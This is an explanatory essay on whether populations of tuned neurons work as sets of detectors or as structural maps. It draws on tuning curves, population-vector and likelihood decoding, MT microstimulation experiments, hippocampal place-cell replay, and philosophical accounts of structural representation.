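# Are populations of tuned neurons sets of detectors or maps?

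## Tuned neurons, population codes, detectors and maps

Many neurons in the brain are tuned, meaning that they fire fastest at a particular value of some variable. Some cells in the visual cortex fire fastest when an edge has a certain tilt. Head-direction cells fire fastest when the animal's head points a certain way, place cells when the animal stands in a certain spot, and grid cells when it stands at any of a regular lattice of spots across the floor. On the standard account, the brain handles a tilt, a heading or a location through the joint activity of many tuned cells rather than through any one of them.

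Some philosophers of cognitive science take a population of tuned neurons to be a collection of detectors, in which each cell works by firing when its own condition holds. Others hold that at least some populations are maps, in which relations among neural states stand for relations in the world, as distances on paper stand for distances on the ground, and that the brain relies on this correspondence. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, whose units can also encode a variable jointly.

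### One cell and its tuning curve

A tuning curve gives a neuron's average response as a function of the value of a stimulus or state. The name comes from radio. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that a tuned neuron responds to a band of values as a radio picks up a band of frequencies. Their classic example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who showed edges to cats and recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many cells there changed their firing rate with the orientation of the edge. Plotted against orientation, such a cell's firing rate forms a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the cell's preferred orientation.

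Suppose a cell has a preferred orientation of 90 degrees, which is vertical. A vertical edge at full contrast makes it fire at 40 spikes per second, and the rate falls on either side of vertical along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. These numbers are invented but realistic. The cell's rate drops to half its peak about 23.5 degrees from vertical, and *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* cites a measured average of 23.4 degrees for a common type of cell in the cat.

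Now suppose that the cell fires at 24 spikes per second. An edge at 70 degrees produces that rate, and so does an edge at 110 degrees, because both lie 20 degrees from the peak. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* describes how higher contrast increases the responses of many V1 cells while the width of the tuning curve stays about the same. A vertical edge that is fainter by the right amount therefore also produces 24 spikes per second, so nobody could determine the edge's orientation or contrast from this rate alone.

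Two more cells of the same kind, with preferred orientations of 60 and 120 degrees, settle the matter:

| Edge | Cell at 60° | Cell at 90° | Cell at 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70°, full contrast | 35 | 24 | 2 |
| 110°, full contrast | 2 | 24 | 35 |
| 90°, low contrast | 8 | 24 | 8 |

The middle cell fires at the same rate in every row, while the outer cells' rates vary. In this idealised case, changing the contrast multiplies all the rates by the same factor, so the ratio between the two outer rates depends only on orientation. The overall level of firing then gives the contrast.

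Real cells are less regular than this. *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* describes one V1 cell whose tuning curve had a half-width of 19.0 degrees at high contrast and 12.2 at the lowest, so for that cell the factor would not quite cancel. Firing is also noisy. In the usual model, which Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003) set out in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes*, the spike count varies between presentations with a variance equal to its mean. Three cells would give an unreliable estimate, and more cells generally give a better one, although how much better depends on whether their noise is correlated. A population code is a scheme of this sort, in which the joint activity of many tuned neurons represents the value of a variable.

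### Population states and activity space

Each row of the table is a population state, which is the list of firing rates of all the neurons in a population at one moment. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) treats the population state as the central object of current work on neural populations, partly because electrodes can now record hundreds or thousands of cells at once. A list of three rates is a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per neuron, and a thousand rates need a thousand dimensions. The activity space of a population is the set of all the states it can take, together with the distances between them.

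A population that encodes orientation occupies only a small part of the space of its possible states. As an edge slowly rotates through 180 degrees, the population state moves smoothly along a curve, which closes on itself because the edge ends up looking as it did at the start. Such a curve, or its higher-dimensional equivalent when more than one variable changes, is a manifold. Bayones and colleagues reserve "manifold" for a shape that recurs reliably in the activity, and use "subspace" for the flat approximation that a statistical method fits to the data.

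The distance between two states depends on the measure. The straight-line distance between the first two rows of the table is about 47 spikes per second, and between the first and the last about 28. Many researchers prefer cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two states from the origin and ignores their lengths. It equals 1 whenever one list of rates is a multiple of the other. By that measure, the idealised cells above would be in the same state for an edge at full contrast and at half contrast, though the straight-line distance between the two states is large. So a claim that the brain responds to the similarity of population states is incomplete without a measure of similarity.

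Distances in activity space also need not match differences in the world, even when the population encodes those differences well. Kriegeskorte and Wei compare two populations that encode every orientation equally well but differ in the width of their tuning curves. With narrow curves, two edges 30 degrees apart may activate entirely separate groups of cells, in which case their states are as far apart as those for two edges at right angles. With wide curves, the groups overlap, the manifold is close to a circle, and the distance between states keeps growing as the orientations move further apart.

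### The population vector

The best-known way to recover a value from a population comes from work on reaching that Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues did in the 1980s. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained monkeys to push a central button and then whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up, each 12.5 centimetres away in a different direction in three-dimensional space. Meanwhile they recorded single cells in the part of the motor cortex that deals with the arm. Of 282 cells, 224 fitted a simple rule:

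rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, and b and k are constants that differ from cell to cell. A cosine is a very broad tuning curve, so each cell changed its rate for movements in almost every direction. The experimenters found no cell that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions, yet the monkeys aimed their arms precisely.

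Georgopoulos and colleagues explained the precision by combining the cells' signals. They drew an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the cell's rate minus b (an arrow of negative length points backwards), and joined the 224 arrows end to end. The resulting arrow, the population vector, pointed close to the actual direction of movement. In earlier experiments, animals moving on a flat surface had to wait up to three seconds before starting, and the population vector already pointed the right way during the wait.

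A simpler version uses the raw rates:

estimate = angle of (r₁u₁ + r₂u₂ + … + rₙuₙ)

where rᵢ is the rate of cell i and uᵢ is an arrow of length one in that cell's preferred direction. If the cells have similar baselines and their preferred directions cover the circle evenly, the baselines cancel.

The population vector needs one adjustment for orientation, which repeats every 180 degrees, while direction repeats every 360. Edges at 1 degree and 179 degrees are almost the same edge, but arrows at those angles point in nearly opposite directions. Adding them leaves a small arrow pointing to 90 degrees, the largest possible error. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* gives this kind of cancellation as one reason why the plain population vector performs badly in V1, where most cells respond to an axis and not to a single direction along it. Doubling every angle before adding, then halving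 the result, corrects the problem. The doubled angles are 2 and 358 degrees, which point in nearly the same direction. For the first row of the table, where the edge is at 70 degrees, the corrected method returns 73. The 3-degree error comes from using only three cells, all on one side of the circle.

Pouget and colleagues point out that the population vector does not account for how noisy each cell is, and that methods that do are somewhat more accurate on average. Their more important point for the dispute between detectors and maps is that the brain almost never has a reason to extract the value as a single number, since the neurons that take a population's activity as input (its reader) can compute with the firing rates directly.

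Their example is telling whether an edge leans slightly to one side or the other of a reference orientation. The sign of a weighted sum of the cells' firing rates is enough to tell. Each cell's weight is the slope of its tuning curve at the reference orientation divided by its average rate there. A cell that prefers the reference orientation gets a weight of zero, because its tuning curve is flat at the peak and a small tilt either way hardly changes its rate. So the population vector shows that an experimenter can recover a direction from the cells, but not whether any reader in the brain does the same sum.

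### Detectors and maps

A vehicle, as philosophers use the term, is a concrete item that stands in for something else, called its target. A vehicle may be a cell's firing, the state of a whole population of cells, a pattern of wiring, or a dot of ink.

A detector is a state that does its job by occurring when a certain condition holds and causing a suitable effect. In a smoke alarm, for example, smoke sets off the siren, which gets people out of the building. Some authors call detectors "indicators" or "receptors". Detectors can also be graded. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin compares the infrared sensor of a garage door, which has two states, with a thermometer, which has a range of them.

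With a street map, what counts is how the marks lie in relation to one another. Imagine a map on which one centimetre stands for 100 metres. The dot for the station lies less than a centimetre from the dot for the museum, and the station itself lies less than 100 metres from the museum itself. The same goes for every other pair of dots. This is a structural correspondence, and the philosopher Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the usual formal condition. Let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. V structurally corresponds to H if there is a function f that maps the vehicles onto the things such that, for any two vehicles v₁ and v₂,

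V(v₁, v₂) holds if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds.

On the street map, f takes each dot to its building, V is "less than a centimetre from" and H is "less than 100 metres from". For a population of orientation-tuned cells, f could take each cell to its preferred orientation, and H could be "differs by less than 10 degrees from". The function need not be one-to-one, so several cells may share a preferred orientation.

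### Why a correspondence alone is cheap

Almost anything meets this condition. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, shows this with a scrambled thermometer, whose column is 12 centimetres high at 0 °C, 44 centimetres at 1 °C and 5 centimetres at 2 °C. The heights no longer rise with the temperature, but someone can still invent a relation that holds between 12 and 44, between 44 and 5, and so on up the scale. That relation among heights matches "one degree cooler than" among temperatures.

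The recipe works for any pairing of vehicles with things and any relation H among the things. If V is defined to hold between two vehicles exactly when H holds between the things paired with them, the condition for a structural correspondence is true by definition. The smoke alarm has a less contrived correspondence, because its sounding state is louder than its silent state and the air is smokier when it sounds than when it is silent. If a correspondence were enough to make something a map, every smoke alarm, doorbell and population of tuned neurons would be a map.

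Those who believe in neural maps therefore require that the system exploit the correspondence, meaning that its success depends on it. Vehicles form a structural representation, or "map" for short, when their structural correspondence with a target is used to perform a task. A traveller with a street map exploits the correspondence, since the route that is shorter on paper is quicker only because distances on paper match those in the town.

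Artiga adopts an intervention test from earlier authors that helps to tell exploitation from mere correspondence. The test is to disturb the match between the relations, keep each vehicle's own link to the world, and see whether performance drops. If a printer shuffles the dots on the street map but leaves each one with its correct name, every dot still stands for its building, but the traveller gets lost. If someone fits the smoke alarm with a siren half as loud but still loud enough to wake the household, the ratio between its two states changes, but people escape as before. The definition of exploitation remains contested, and under some rival definitions the smoke alarm would also count as exploiting the correspondence.

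In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between a neural response that carries information about a feature and one that is also functional, meaning that downstream processes use the information. Activity might spill over from a region that performs some function into a neighbour that plays no part in it. An experimenter could then read the feature from the neighbour's activity, even though the brain doesn't use it there. Similarly, an experimenter may find that relations among neurons give a population's activity space a close match to the world, even though downstream processes don't depend on that match.

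### Three relations among neurons

At least three relations among neurons might serve as V, and writers on the subject often shift from one to another.

Distance in the tissue looks the most like a map. Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, gives V1 as an example of one structure mirroring another, because cells close together there respond to places close together in the visual field. Neuroscientists call any such topographic layout a "map", but this use of the word doesn't imply that the brain exploits the layout. Artiga mentions an explanation of the layout that doesn't require the brain to exploit it. Cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to have strong connections, and long connections use more energy, so putting those cells side by side saves energy. If this fully explains the layout, moving the cells without changing their responses or outgoing connections would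 make vision no worse.

Similarity between population states is a relation between states of the whole population, usually at different times, and not between cells. It doesn't depend on where the cells are. Kriegeskorte and Wei stress that all the distances between states stay the same if the neurons trade places, and even if certain mixtures of the neurons' tuning curves replace the original curves. A downstream reader might come to depend on these distances, since a neuron that adds up its inputs with fixed weights will receive nearly the same total from two states that are close enough together. Whether that amounts to using the similarity, or is only a by-product of adding, is disputed.

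Connection strength depends on synapses, the junctions through which one cell drives another. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, found that excitatory neurons in the mouse's visual cortex are also more likely to connect if they respond to similar things. A later study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, re-examined the finding in 706 connected pairs of cells. Their responses were more alike than those of pairs whose fibres ran close enough to form a synapse but had not done so. Closeness in the tissue therefore cannot account for the whole pattern of wiring, though the result does not show what the pattern is for.

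Distances in the tissue, connections between cells and distances in activity space can vary independently. In principle, rearranging the cell bodies while keeping every connection intact would change only the distances in the tissue. Cells that took their input from the eye and had no connections with one another could still pass through the same population states, at the same distances in activity space. In living brains, though, the three relations often go together. A cell that responds best to near-vertical edges may have neighbours that do so too and strong connections with other such cells, while the population states for two near-vertical edges lie close together in activity space. Each relation gives a structural correspondence with the same set of orientations, but finding one does not establish the others. A further question is which of the three, if any, the brain uses.

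## The view that a tuned population is a set of detectors

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

The detector view owes much to Horace Barlow, a British neuroscientist who studied vision. In the 1950s Barlow described cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving things such as bugs. *Single Units and Sensation*, his 1972 paper, proposed five general claims about the brain, which it called dogmas (reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*). The first is that an account of how each nerve cell influences and is influenced by other cells is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word. The fifth is that fast firing in such a cell corresponds to high certainty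 that its trigger feature, the pattern it responds to, is present.

Barlow suggested that a "college of cardinals" does the perceiving, rather than the single "pontifical" cell at the top that William James had imagined. On this picture, a population of tuned neurons is a collection of cells, each with its own trigger feature. The V1 cell that prefers vertical edges and fires at 24 spikes per second, well below its peak of 40, signals moderate certainty that a vertical edge is present. The cells that prefer 60 and 120 degrees each signal a degree of certainty about their own orientation.

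In a passage that Information Philosopher quotes, the vision scientist David Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors the cells' activity, so perception must ultimately depend on that activity. But he objected that the first dogma leaves out the computational theory, an account of what the cells compute and why. A complete record of what every cell does might not explain why the arrangement works. The first dogma also covers how cells influence one another, so someone could accept it and still believe that the connections between cells form a map.

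The doctrine fits the early visual system better than it fits some other regions. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* points out that cells in the motor cortex are tuned to both movement speed and muscle force, so it is hard to assign each cell one trigger feature.

### Receptors as relays

William Ramsey gives one of the best-known philosophical accounts of detectors, which he calls receptors, in his book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). According to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, Ramsey argued that receptors are mere causal mediators and therefore not representations.

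When someone flips a lamp's switch, current flows through the wire and the bulb lights up. An electrician can explain this without claiming that the current represents the flip. A photoreceptor in the eye seems similar, since light changes its state and its state changes the next cell. If those causal steps are all there is to explain, calling the photoreceptor's state a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

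Other philosophers accept this account but not the conclusion. Artiga uses the label "liberal" for views on which the firing of a photoreceptor counts as a representation. A liberal and a follower of Ramsey can agree about how a tuned population works and disagree only about whether to call its activity a representation.

Ramsey also did not think that the brain contains only receptors. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski list him among the philosophers who have proposed the rat's hippocampus, where the place cells are, as an example of an internal map. The detector view takes its description of a receptor from Ramsey, but it therefore goes further than he did by holding that a tuned population is only a set of receptors.

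### The list argument

Artiga gives an argument for the detector view, using the example of a photoreceptor whose activity changes with the light. A three-column table could list the cell's possible levels of activity, the light intensity that goes with each level, and each level's downstream effect. The table would explain how the cell does its job without relating any row to another, so the relations among the levels seem to play no part.

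Suppose that dim, medium and bright light produce activity levels of 10, 20 and 30, which make the pupil open wide, open halfway and narrow, respectively. Now suppose instead that the three intensities produce levels of 20, 30 and 10, and that 20 makes the pupil open wide, 30 makes it open halfway and 10 makes it narrow. The levels no longer rise with the light, but the pupil responds to each intensity as before.

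The shortest list of this kind has two rows, as in Artiga's example of a simplified cell in a cricket's hearing organ. The cell is on when a hunting bat's ultrasound is present and off otherwise. As with the smoke alarm's quieter siren, changing the ratio between the two states' firing rates would do no harm as long as each state still corresponded to the same condition.

The argument shows that a mechanism can do this job without relying on the order of its states, but not that all actual mechanisms work this way. The pupil example works only because the effects in the third column change to suit the new levels. If the next cell fired in proportion to its input, the scrambled levels would move the pupil the wrong way, and someone would have to rewire that cell to give each level its own effect. Artiga allows that some detectors might rely on the order of their states.

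It also concerns a single cell, so it has to be extended to cover a population. If each population state had its own row and a reader could distinguish 40 firing rates in each cell, three cells would need 64,000 rows and ten cells about 10 quadrillion. No animal could acquire a separate response to that many states, most of which would never occur in its lifetime. Defenders of the detector view need a much shorter list, with one entry per cell, and a reader that can take the cells one by one and still perform well.

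### Reading the cells one at a time

In *Optimal representation of sensory information by neural populations*, Jazayeri and Movshon (2006) describe a reader that computes the likelihood of each possible value of a variable from the spikes that have just arrived. The likelihood of a value x is the probability that x would produce exactly those spikes.

Let rᵢ be the number of spikes that cell i fires in one second, and let fᵢ(x) be the height of the cell's tuning curve at x. If the spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, which is the usual model of noisy firing, the probability for one cell is

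p(rᵢ | x) = fᵢ(x)^rᵢ × e^(−fᵢ(x)) / rᵢ!

If the noise in each cell is also independent of the noise in the others, the probability for the whole population is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log L(x) = Σ rᵢ log fᵢ(x) − Σ fᵢ(x)

This leaves out the term with rᵢ!, which is the same for every x and so does not affect how values of x compare. The second sum can also be left out if the tuning curves have the same sum at every x, as they roughly do when the preferred values cover the range evenly. Jazayeri and Movshon call this assumption plausible but say it needs to be verified experimentally.

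The remaining term is a weighted sum of spike counts. Each spike from cell i adds log fᵢ(x) to the total for x, an amount that depends only on x and the cell's own tuning curve.

An edge at 70 degrees made the three V1 cells, with preferred orientations of 60, 90 and 120 degrees, fire at 35, 24 and 2 spikes per second. The middle cell alone cannot distinguish this edge from one at 110 degrees, but the weighted vote can. With natural logarithms, each spike from the 60-degree cell adds 3 more to the total for 70 degrees than to the total for 110. Each spike from the 120-degree cell does the reverse, and spikes from the middle cell add equally to both. The total for 70 degrees is therefore ahead by 35 × 3 − 2 × 3 = 99, an overwhelming margin. The reader tells the two edges apart by adding up the cells' contributions, without comparing any cell with another.

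Jazayeri and Movshon explain that the same weights work at every contrast if higher contrast multiplies the tuning curves without changing their shape. A fainter edge at 70 degrees would produce fewer spikes and a smaller margin over other orientations, but 70 degrees would still rank first on average.

A simple circuit could do this calculation. It would have one output neuron for each candidate value, and the strength of each connection would be the logarithm of the input cell's tuning curve at that value. The brain could use the same outputs to identify a stimulus, by picking the most active output neuron; to decide between two candidates, by taking the difference between their outputs; and to detect a known stimulus, by comparing one output with a threshold.

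The weights stay the same, but the cells that matter most depend on the task. When the candidates are opposite directions of motion, the cells that prefer those directions count most. When the candidates are only 12 degrees apart, those cells add almost equally to both totals, and cells with preferred directions further to the side count most. As the angle between the candidates shrinks towards zero, the difference between a cell's two weights becomes proportional to the weight that Pouget, Dayan and Zemel gave for telling which way an edge leans.

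This supports the detector view but requires a change to Barlow's fifth dogma. A cell's firing is evidence about every value of the variable, including against some of them, not only about its trigger feature.

The weak point of the detector view is its assumption that neurons are independent. Jazayeri and Movshon accept that the noise in different neurons is usually correlated, but argue that a decoder could not realistically correct for the correlations, because they vary with the stimulus, which is still unknown. But Graf, Kohn and colleagues (2011) found that a decoder trained on the measured responses of real neurons, including their correlations, did better than one that used a standard formula. With correlated noise, the best weight for one cell can depend on which other cells are in the pool, so the cells are not quite separate detectors. This gives little support to the map view,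 however, because two cells can share noise that doesn't match any relation in the world.

### Stimulating the cells that respond to motion

The most direct evidence about how a brain reads a tuned population comes from the middle temporal area (MT, or V5), a region of the monkey's visual cortex where most cells are tuned to the direction of motion. William Newsome and colleagues at Stanford trained monkeys to watch a cloud of dots and report which of two opposite directions they saw. Some of the dots moved together in one of those directions, while the rest moved at random. The task was harder when a smaller share of the dots moved together.

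Born and Bradley (2005) describe one result that Barlow might have welcomed. When the dots moved along a cell's preferred axis, most single MT cells distinguished the two directions at least as well as the monkey did. Yet no single cell had much influence on the decision. Random fluctuations in a cell's firing predicted the monkey's choice with an average score of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. A later analysis estimated that the monkeys were pooling roughly 70 to 100 cells. In another task, where the two directions were very close together, single cells were at best two to three times less sensitive than the animal.

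These recordings could not prove that the monkeys relied on MT, so Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and Newsome (1990) stimulated the cells directly. MT cells with similar preferred directions lie close together, so a small current from an electrode can activate a cluster of them. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes the design, in which the dots moved in either the preferred direction of the cells near the electrode or the opposite direction, and the monkey answered by moving its eyes to one of two targets. A correct answer earned a drink. On trials with stimulation, the monkeys' judgements shifted towards the preferred direction of the stimulated cells. The monkeys had no incentive to go along with the current, since only the dots determined which answer was correct.

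Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) concluded from this and related work that motion judgements in the task rely heavily on the direction-tuned cells of MT. A later study, *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys. It found that the effect of stimulation on direction judgements depended on how strongly the cells at the site were also tuned to binocular disparity, a cue to depth. So the brain apparently gives some direction-tuned cells in MT more weight than others.

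Defenders of the detector view would predict the main result, that activating cells tuned to upward motion makes the monkey more likely to report upward motion. Pressing the test button on a smoke alarm likewise empties a building just as smoke would. But the task had only two possible answers, so the brain could perform it by comparing the totals of two pools of detectors, without treating some directions as closer together than others. The experiment shows that the cells matter to the decision, but not whether relations among them also matter.

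### When two signals conflict

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, noted that nobody knew exactly how the rest of the brain interprets activity in MT. Nichols and Newsome (2002) had studied that question by giving monkeys many possible answers instead of two. According to Liu and Wang (2008), in *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment*, dots appeared for one second inside a ring, and the monkey then looked at the point on the ring that the dots had moved towards. The motion was easy to see. On some trials, the experimenters also stimulated MT cells that preferred a different direction.

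Born and Bradley explain that if the brain takes the direction from the most active cells, a rule called winner-take-all, the monkey should report either the direction of the dots or the preferred direction of the stimulated cells. If the brain averages over the activity of the whole population, the report should fall somewhere in between. The reports usually did fall in between, both in this experiment and in earlier ones in which monkeys followed a moving target with their eyes. But Nichols and Newsome argued that the brain might use both averaging and winner-take-all.

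The monkeys might also have seen two directions at once and chosen a direction between them because they had to give a single answer. Born and Bradley raise this possibility but say there is no evidence for it.

Averaging is hard to explain on the detector view. Suppose the dots move at 0 degrees, the stimulated cells prefer 60 degrees, and the monkey looks towards 30. A list of detectors might link activity in the cells that prefer 0 degrees to a look towards 0, and activity in the stimulated cells to a look towards 60. Neither entry includes 30 degrees. To get a look towards 30 from these two entries, the brain seems to need the fact that 30 lies between 0 and 60, which is a relation among directions.

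The likelihood reader offers a way out. For bell-shaped tuning curves on a circle, like those in MT, Jazayeri and Movshon show that the weights become cosines:

log L(θ) = k Σ rᵢ cos(θ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the preferred direction of cell i, and k is larger when the tuning is sharper. A spike from a cell that prefers leftward motion raises the total for left, lowers the total for right and leaves the totals for up and down unchanged.

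Now suppose that the dots produce 100 spikes in cells that prefer 0 degrees and the current produces 100 in cells that prefer 60. Without the constant k, the totals for 0 and 60 degrees are each 100 + 50 = 150. The total for 30 degrees is about 86.6 + 86.6, or 173, so 30 degrees wins even though neither group prefers it. The winning direction is always the one the population vector gives.

This sum never produces winner-take-all. With the two groups 120 degrees apart, the midpoint still has the higher total, 100 to 50. Liu and Wang obtained both outcomes by simulating a reader with 2,048 excitatory and 512 inhibitory neurons. The excitatory neurons connected most strongly to others with similar preferred directions, while the inhibition spread widely. The network settled on a direction between the two signals when they were close together, but one signal suppressed the other when they were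 far apart. At intermediate distances, the network averaged the signals on some trials and selected one on others, a pattern experimenters could look for in monkeys. The mechanism remains a hypothesis, since Nichols and Newsome recorded the monkeys' behaviour but not their neurons.

Both models build in the geometry of the circle, since the cosine weights and the simulation's connection strengths depend on the angle between two directions. Defenders of the detector view can reply that this geometry is in the reader's weights, not in any relation among the MT cells. Each of Jazayeri and Movshon's weights links one input cell to one output neuron, and the circuit only adds the weighted inputs. An animal could learn the weights for 30 degrees from experience of motion at 30 degrees alone. The weights would then follow a cosine because each cell's tuning curve is a smooth bell.

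The reply works less well for Liu and Wang's network, where the reader is itself a tuned population that averages or picks a winner because of how its own cells connect to one another. Defenders of the detector view could treat those connections, too, as a long list of separate links between cells. Whether that description is fair, or such a reader is already using relations among the cells, depends on what "using" a relation means.

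## The view that some tuned populations are maps

### Resemblance and activity spaces

A wax figure of Abraham Lincoln resembles him because it shares some of his properties, such as his height and the width of his nose. Neurons can't resemble most things in this way, since a cell that responds to red is not itself red. In *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, O'Brien and Opie (2004) rely instead on second-order resemblance, the structural correspondence that a street map has with a town. They also require the correspondence to affect how the system is disposed to behave towards the things it represents.

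The philosopher Paul Churchland is the best-known advocate of applying this idea to activity spaces. Suppose two similar faces produce population states close together, while a face and a teapot produce states far apart. Distance in activity space then corresponds to how dissimilar the things seen are, and the brain might use that distance to judge their dissimilarity.

Some evidence suggests that people judge similarity by comparing population states. People differ slightly in how similar they find various objects, and Charest and colleagues (2014) found that the structure of a person's brain activity predicted how that person's judgements differed from other people's. This is not proof, because whatever shapes the activity space might also shape the judgements independently of it.

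### How similarity could cause success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski give the most detailed account of what it would mean for a brain to depend on such a correspondence. They begin with James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if, under some background conditions, an intervention that changes X would also change Y, as long as the intervention doesn't affect Y by another route. Here X is the degree of structural correspondence between a vehicle and its target, and Y is how well the system performs its task. For a rat in a maze, Y could be how often it finds the food.

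Gładziejewski and Miłkowski claim only that performance improves with similarity within a certain range, because more similarity does not always help. A street map that showed every paving stone would take too long to read, and a statistical model that fits the noise in past data tends to predict new data badly.

One objection is that nobody can change the similarity between a map and a maze without changing the map or the maze. It seems simpler to say that the map's structure, rather than its similarity to the maze, causes the rat's success.

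Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that this confuses what an animal does with how successful it is. In an invented example, a rat can reach some food by a short route through a door or a long route around a wall. The rat tries the door only if its brain contains a strong link between the cells for the door's two sides.

| | Door open | Door shut |
|---|---|---|
| Link present | Takes the short route and arrives quickly | Runs to the door and has to turn back |
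| Link absent | Takes the long route unnecessarily | Takes the long route, the best one available |

Adding the link changes the rat's route in both columns, but it helps the rat when the door is open and delays it when the door is shut. Someone who knew only about the rat's brain could predict its route but not whether the route would be good. To predict that, they would need to know whether the brain matched the maze.

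Woodward requires causal relationships to be systematic and to hold across a range of conditions. The rat's success is related in this way to how similar its map is to the maze, but not to the structure of its brain, since the same change to the brain can help, hurt or make no difference. If an experimenter altered the rat's map and rebuilt the maze to match, the rat would behave differently and do just as well as before.

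### Two marks of a map

Thermostats and smoke alarms also have some structural correspondence with the world, so Gładziejewski and Miłkowski give two marks that distinguish maps from detectors.

The first is that a map needs the relations among its parts to do its job. They argue that a thermostat does not, for much the same reason as the photoreceptor in the list argument.

The second is that control comes partly from inside the system. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski compare two people crossing a city. One has made the trip many times and reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other is a stranger who follows satellite navigation. The streets determine the first person's turns, but the second person's turns also depend on what the device has stored and how it calculates a route.

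An indirect connection to the target is not enough for the second mark. Some bacteria contain magnetic particles that respond to magnetic north, which lies in the direction of the oxygen-free water the bacteria need. The particles never respond to the water, but they are still detectors, because all they do is react to something in the environment.

A map, by contrast, can be useful when there is nothing to react to. Someone can plan next year's holiday on a map, or consider a route and decide against it. Next year's journey doesn't exist yet, so it can't be causing anything on the map. For neurons to be useful in this way, the activity that the brain generates internally has to unfold in a way that resembles what would happen in the world. If a rat's cells fired in a random order while it slept, the activity would come from inside but would not help the rat plan a route.

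Real systems probably combine maps with detectors. Satellite navigation needs a signal to locate the car, and an internal model that was never corrected would become less and less accurate. The direction-tuned cells in MT do not show the second mark, at least in the experiments with moving dots, because either the dots or the electrode drove them throughout. The hippocampus is a better place to look for it.

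### Place cells and replay

Place cells are the standard example of a neural map. Between them, they indicate a rat's position accurately.

That alone does not make them a map. If pressing a lever in one corner of an enclosure produces food, a rat could learn to press it whenever the cell for that corner fires. The rat would be using the cell as a detector, and relations among the cells wouldn't matter.

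Co-activation, the tendency of cells to fire together or in quick succession, is a promising candidate for the relation that would make place cells a map. Cells that prefer nearby places tend to activate one another, probably because a rat walking from one place to the next activates them in turn, which strengthens the connections between them. The layout of the tissue doesn't supply this relation, since neighbouring place cells need not prefer neighbouring places.

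Researchers can measure this structure without knowing any cell's preferred place. Gava (2021) built 102 graphs from recordings of the hippocampus, covering 260,058 pairs of cells. Each point was a cell, and each line had a weight equal to the correlation between the firing of the two cells it joined.

The most striking evidence is that when a rat is resting or asleep, its place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes through an enclosure. Some of these sequences, which neuroscientists call replay, repeat routes that the rat has taken before. Others occur just before the rat sets off, and correspond to the route it is about to take. These routes often lead to a place where the rat has found food or has seen someone put food.

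The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes how a rat might use such sequences to plan. Suppose that one route to the food passes through three places and another through six, all evenly spaced. The rat's brain runs through both sequences, the shorter one finishes first, and the rat takes the shorter route. This works only if cells that fire in quick succession stand for places that are close together. In practice, the search probably spreads across many cells in parallel instead of following one route at a time.

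If rats plan in this way, place cells have both marks of a map, because the choice of route depends on relations among the cells and the sequences run without input from the places they stand for. But the evidence that rats use the sequences for planning is mostly correlational. A sequence that predicts the rat's route might be a by-product of a decision made elsewhere in the brain.

It is also unclear what the relations among place cells correspond to. When experimenters changed the shape of a track as rats explored it, the cells' preferred places kept their order along the track but did not vary with its metrical features. This suggests a map more like a diagram of an underground railway than a scale drawing. But in another experiment, rats moved among four identical boxes through doors that experimenters could lock. Although the rats knew which boxes were connected, their place cells did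 not respond when the connections changed. Gava found that learning to associate a new place with a reward increased the number of triangles of cells that fired together, so co-activation seems to depend on more than the arrangement of places.

None of this rules out a useful correspondence, since a street map can be useful despite its errors. But it makes it harder to say which correspondence the rat is supposed to be exploiting.

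### Shea's general account

In a 2014 paper and a 2018 book, Shea developed a theory of when a correspondence of this kind determines what a neural state represents. It begins with what he calls task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has helped to stabilise. For example, reaching the food is a task function for a rat that can get there from many starting points and has learned to do so because it was fed there.

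A structural correspondence is exploitable, in Shea's sense, if later processing is sensitive to the relation among the vehicles and the corresponding relation in the world matters to the system's tasks. For example, processing in the hippocampus is sensitive to which cells fire together but not to the colour of the cells, and distance matters to a rat looking for a short route. The correspondence is exploited if it directly explains how the system performs its task.

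The word "directly" matters because co-activation could, by chance, match differences in brightness between places even better than it matches the distances between them. The cells would still represent distance, not brightness, because a short route saves the rat time whether or not the places along it are equally bright.

Shea illustrates the account with a toy car invented by the philosopher Robert Cummins. A pin runs along a slot in a card as the car moves forward. When the slot bends right, the pin turns the wheels right. If the bends in the slot match those in the track, the car gets to the end without hitting the walls. The car has no sensor for the walls. It only needs to start with the pin in the right place and move the pin in step with its wheels.

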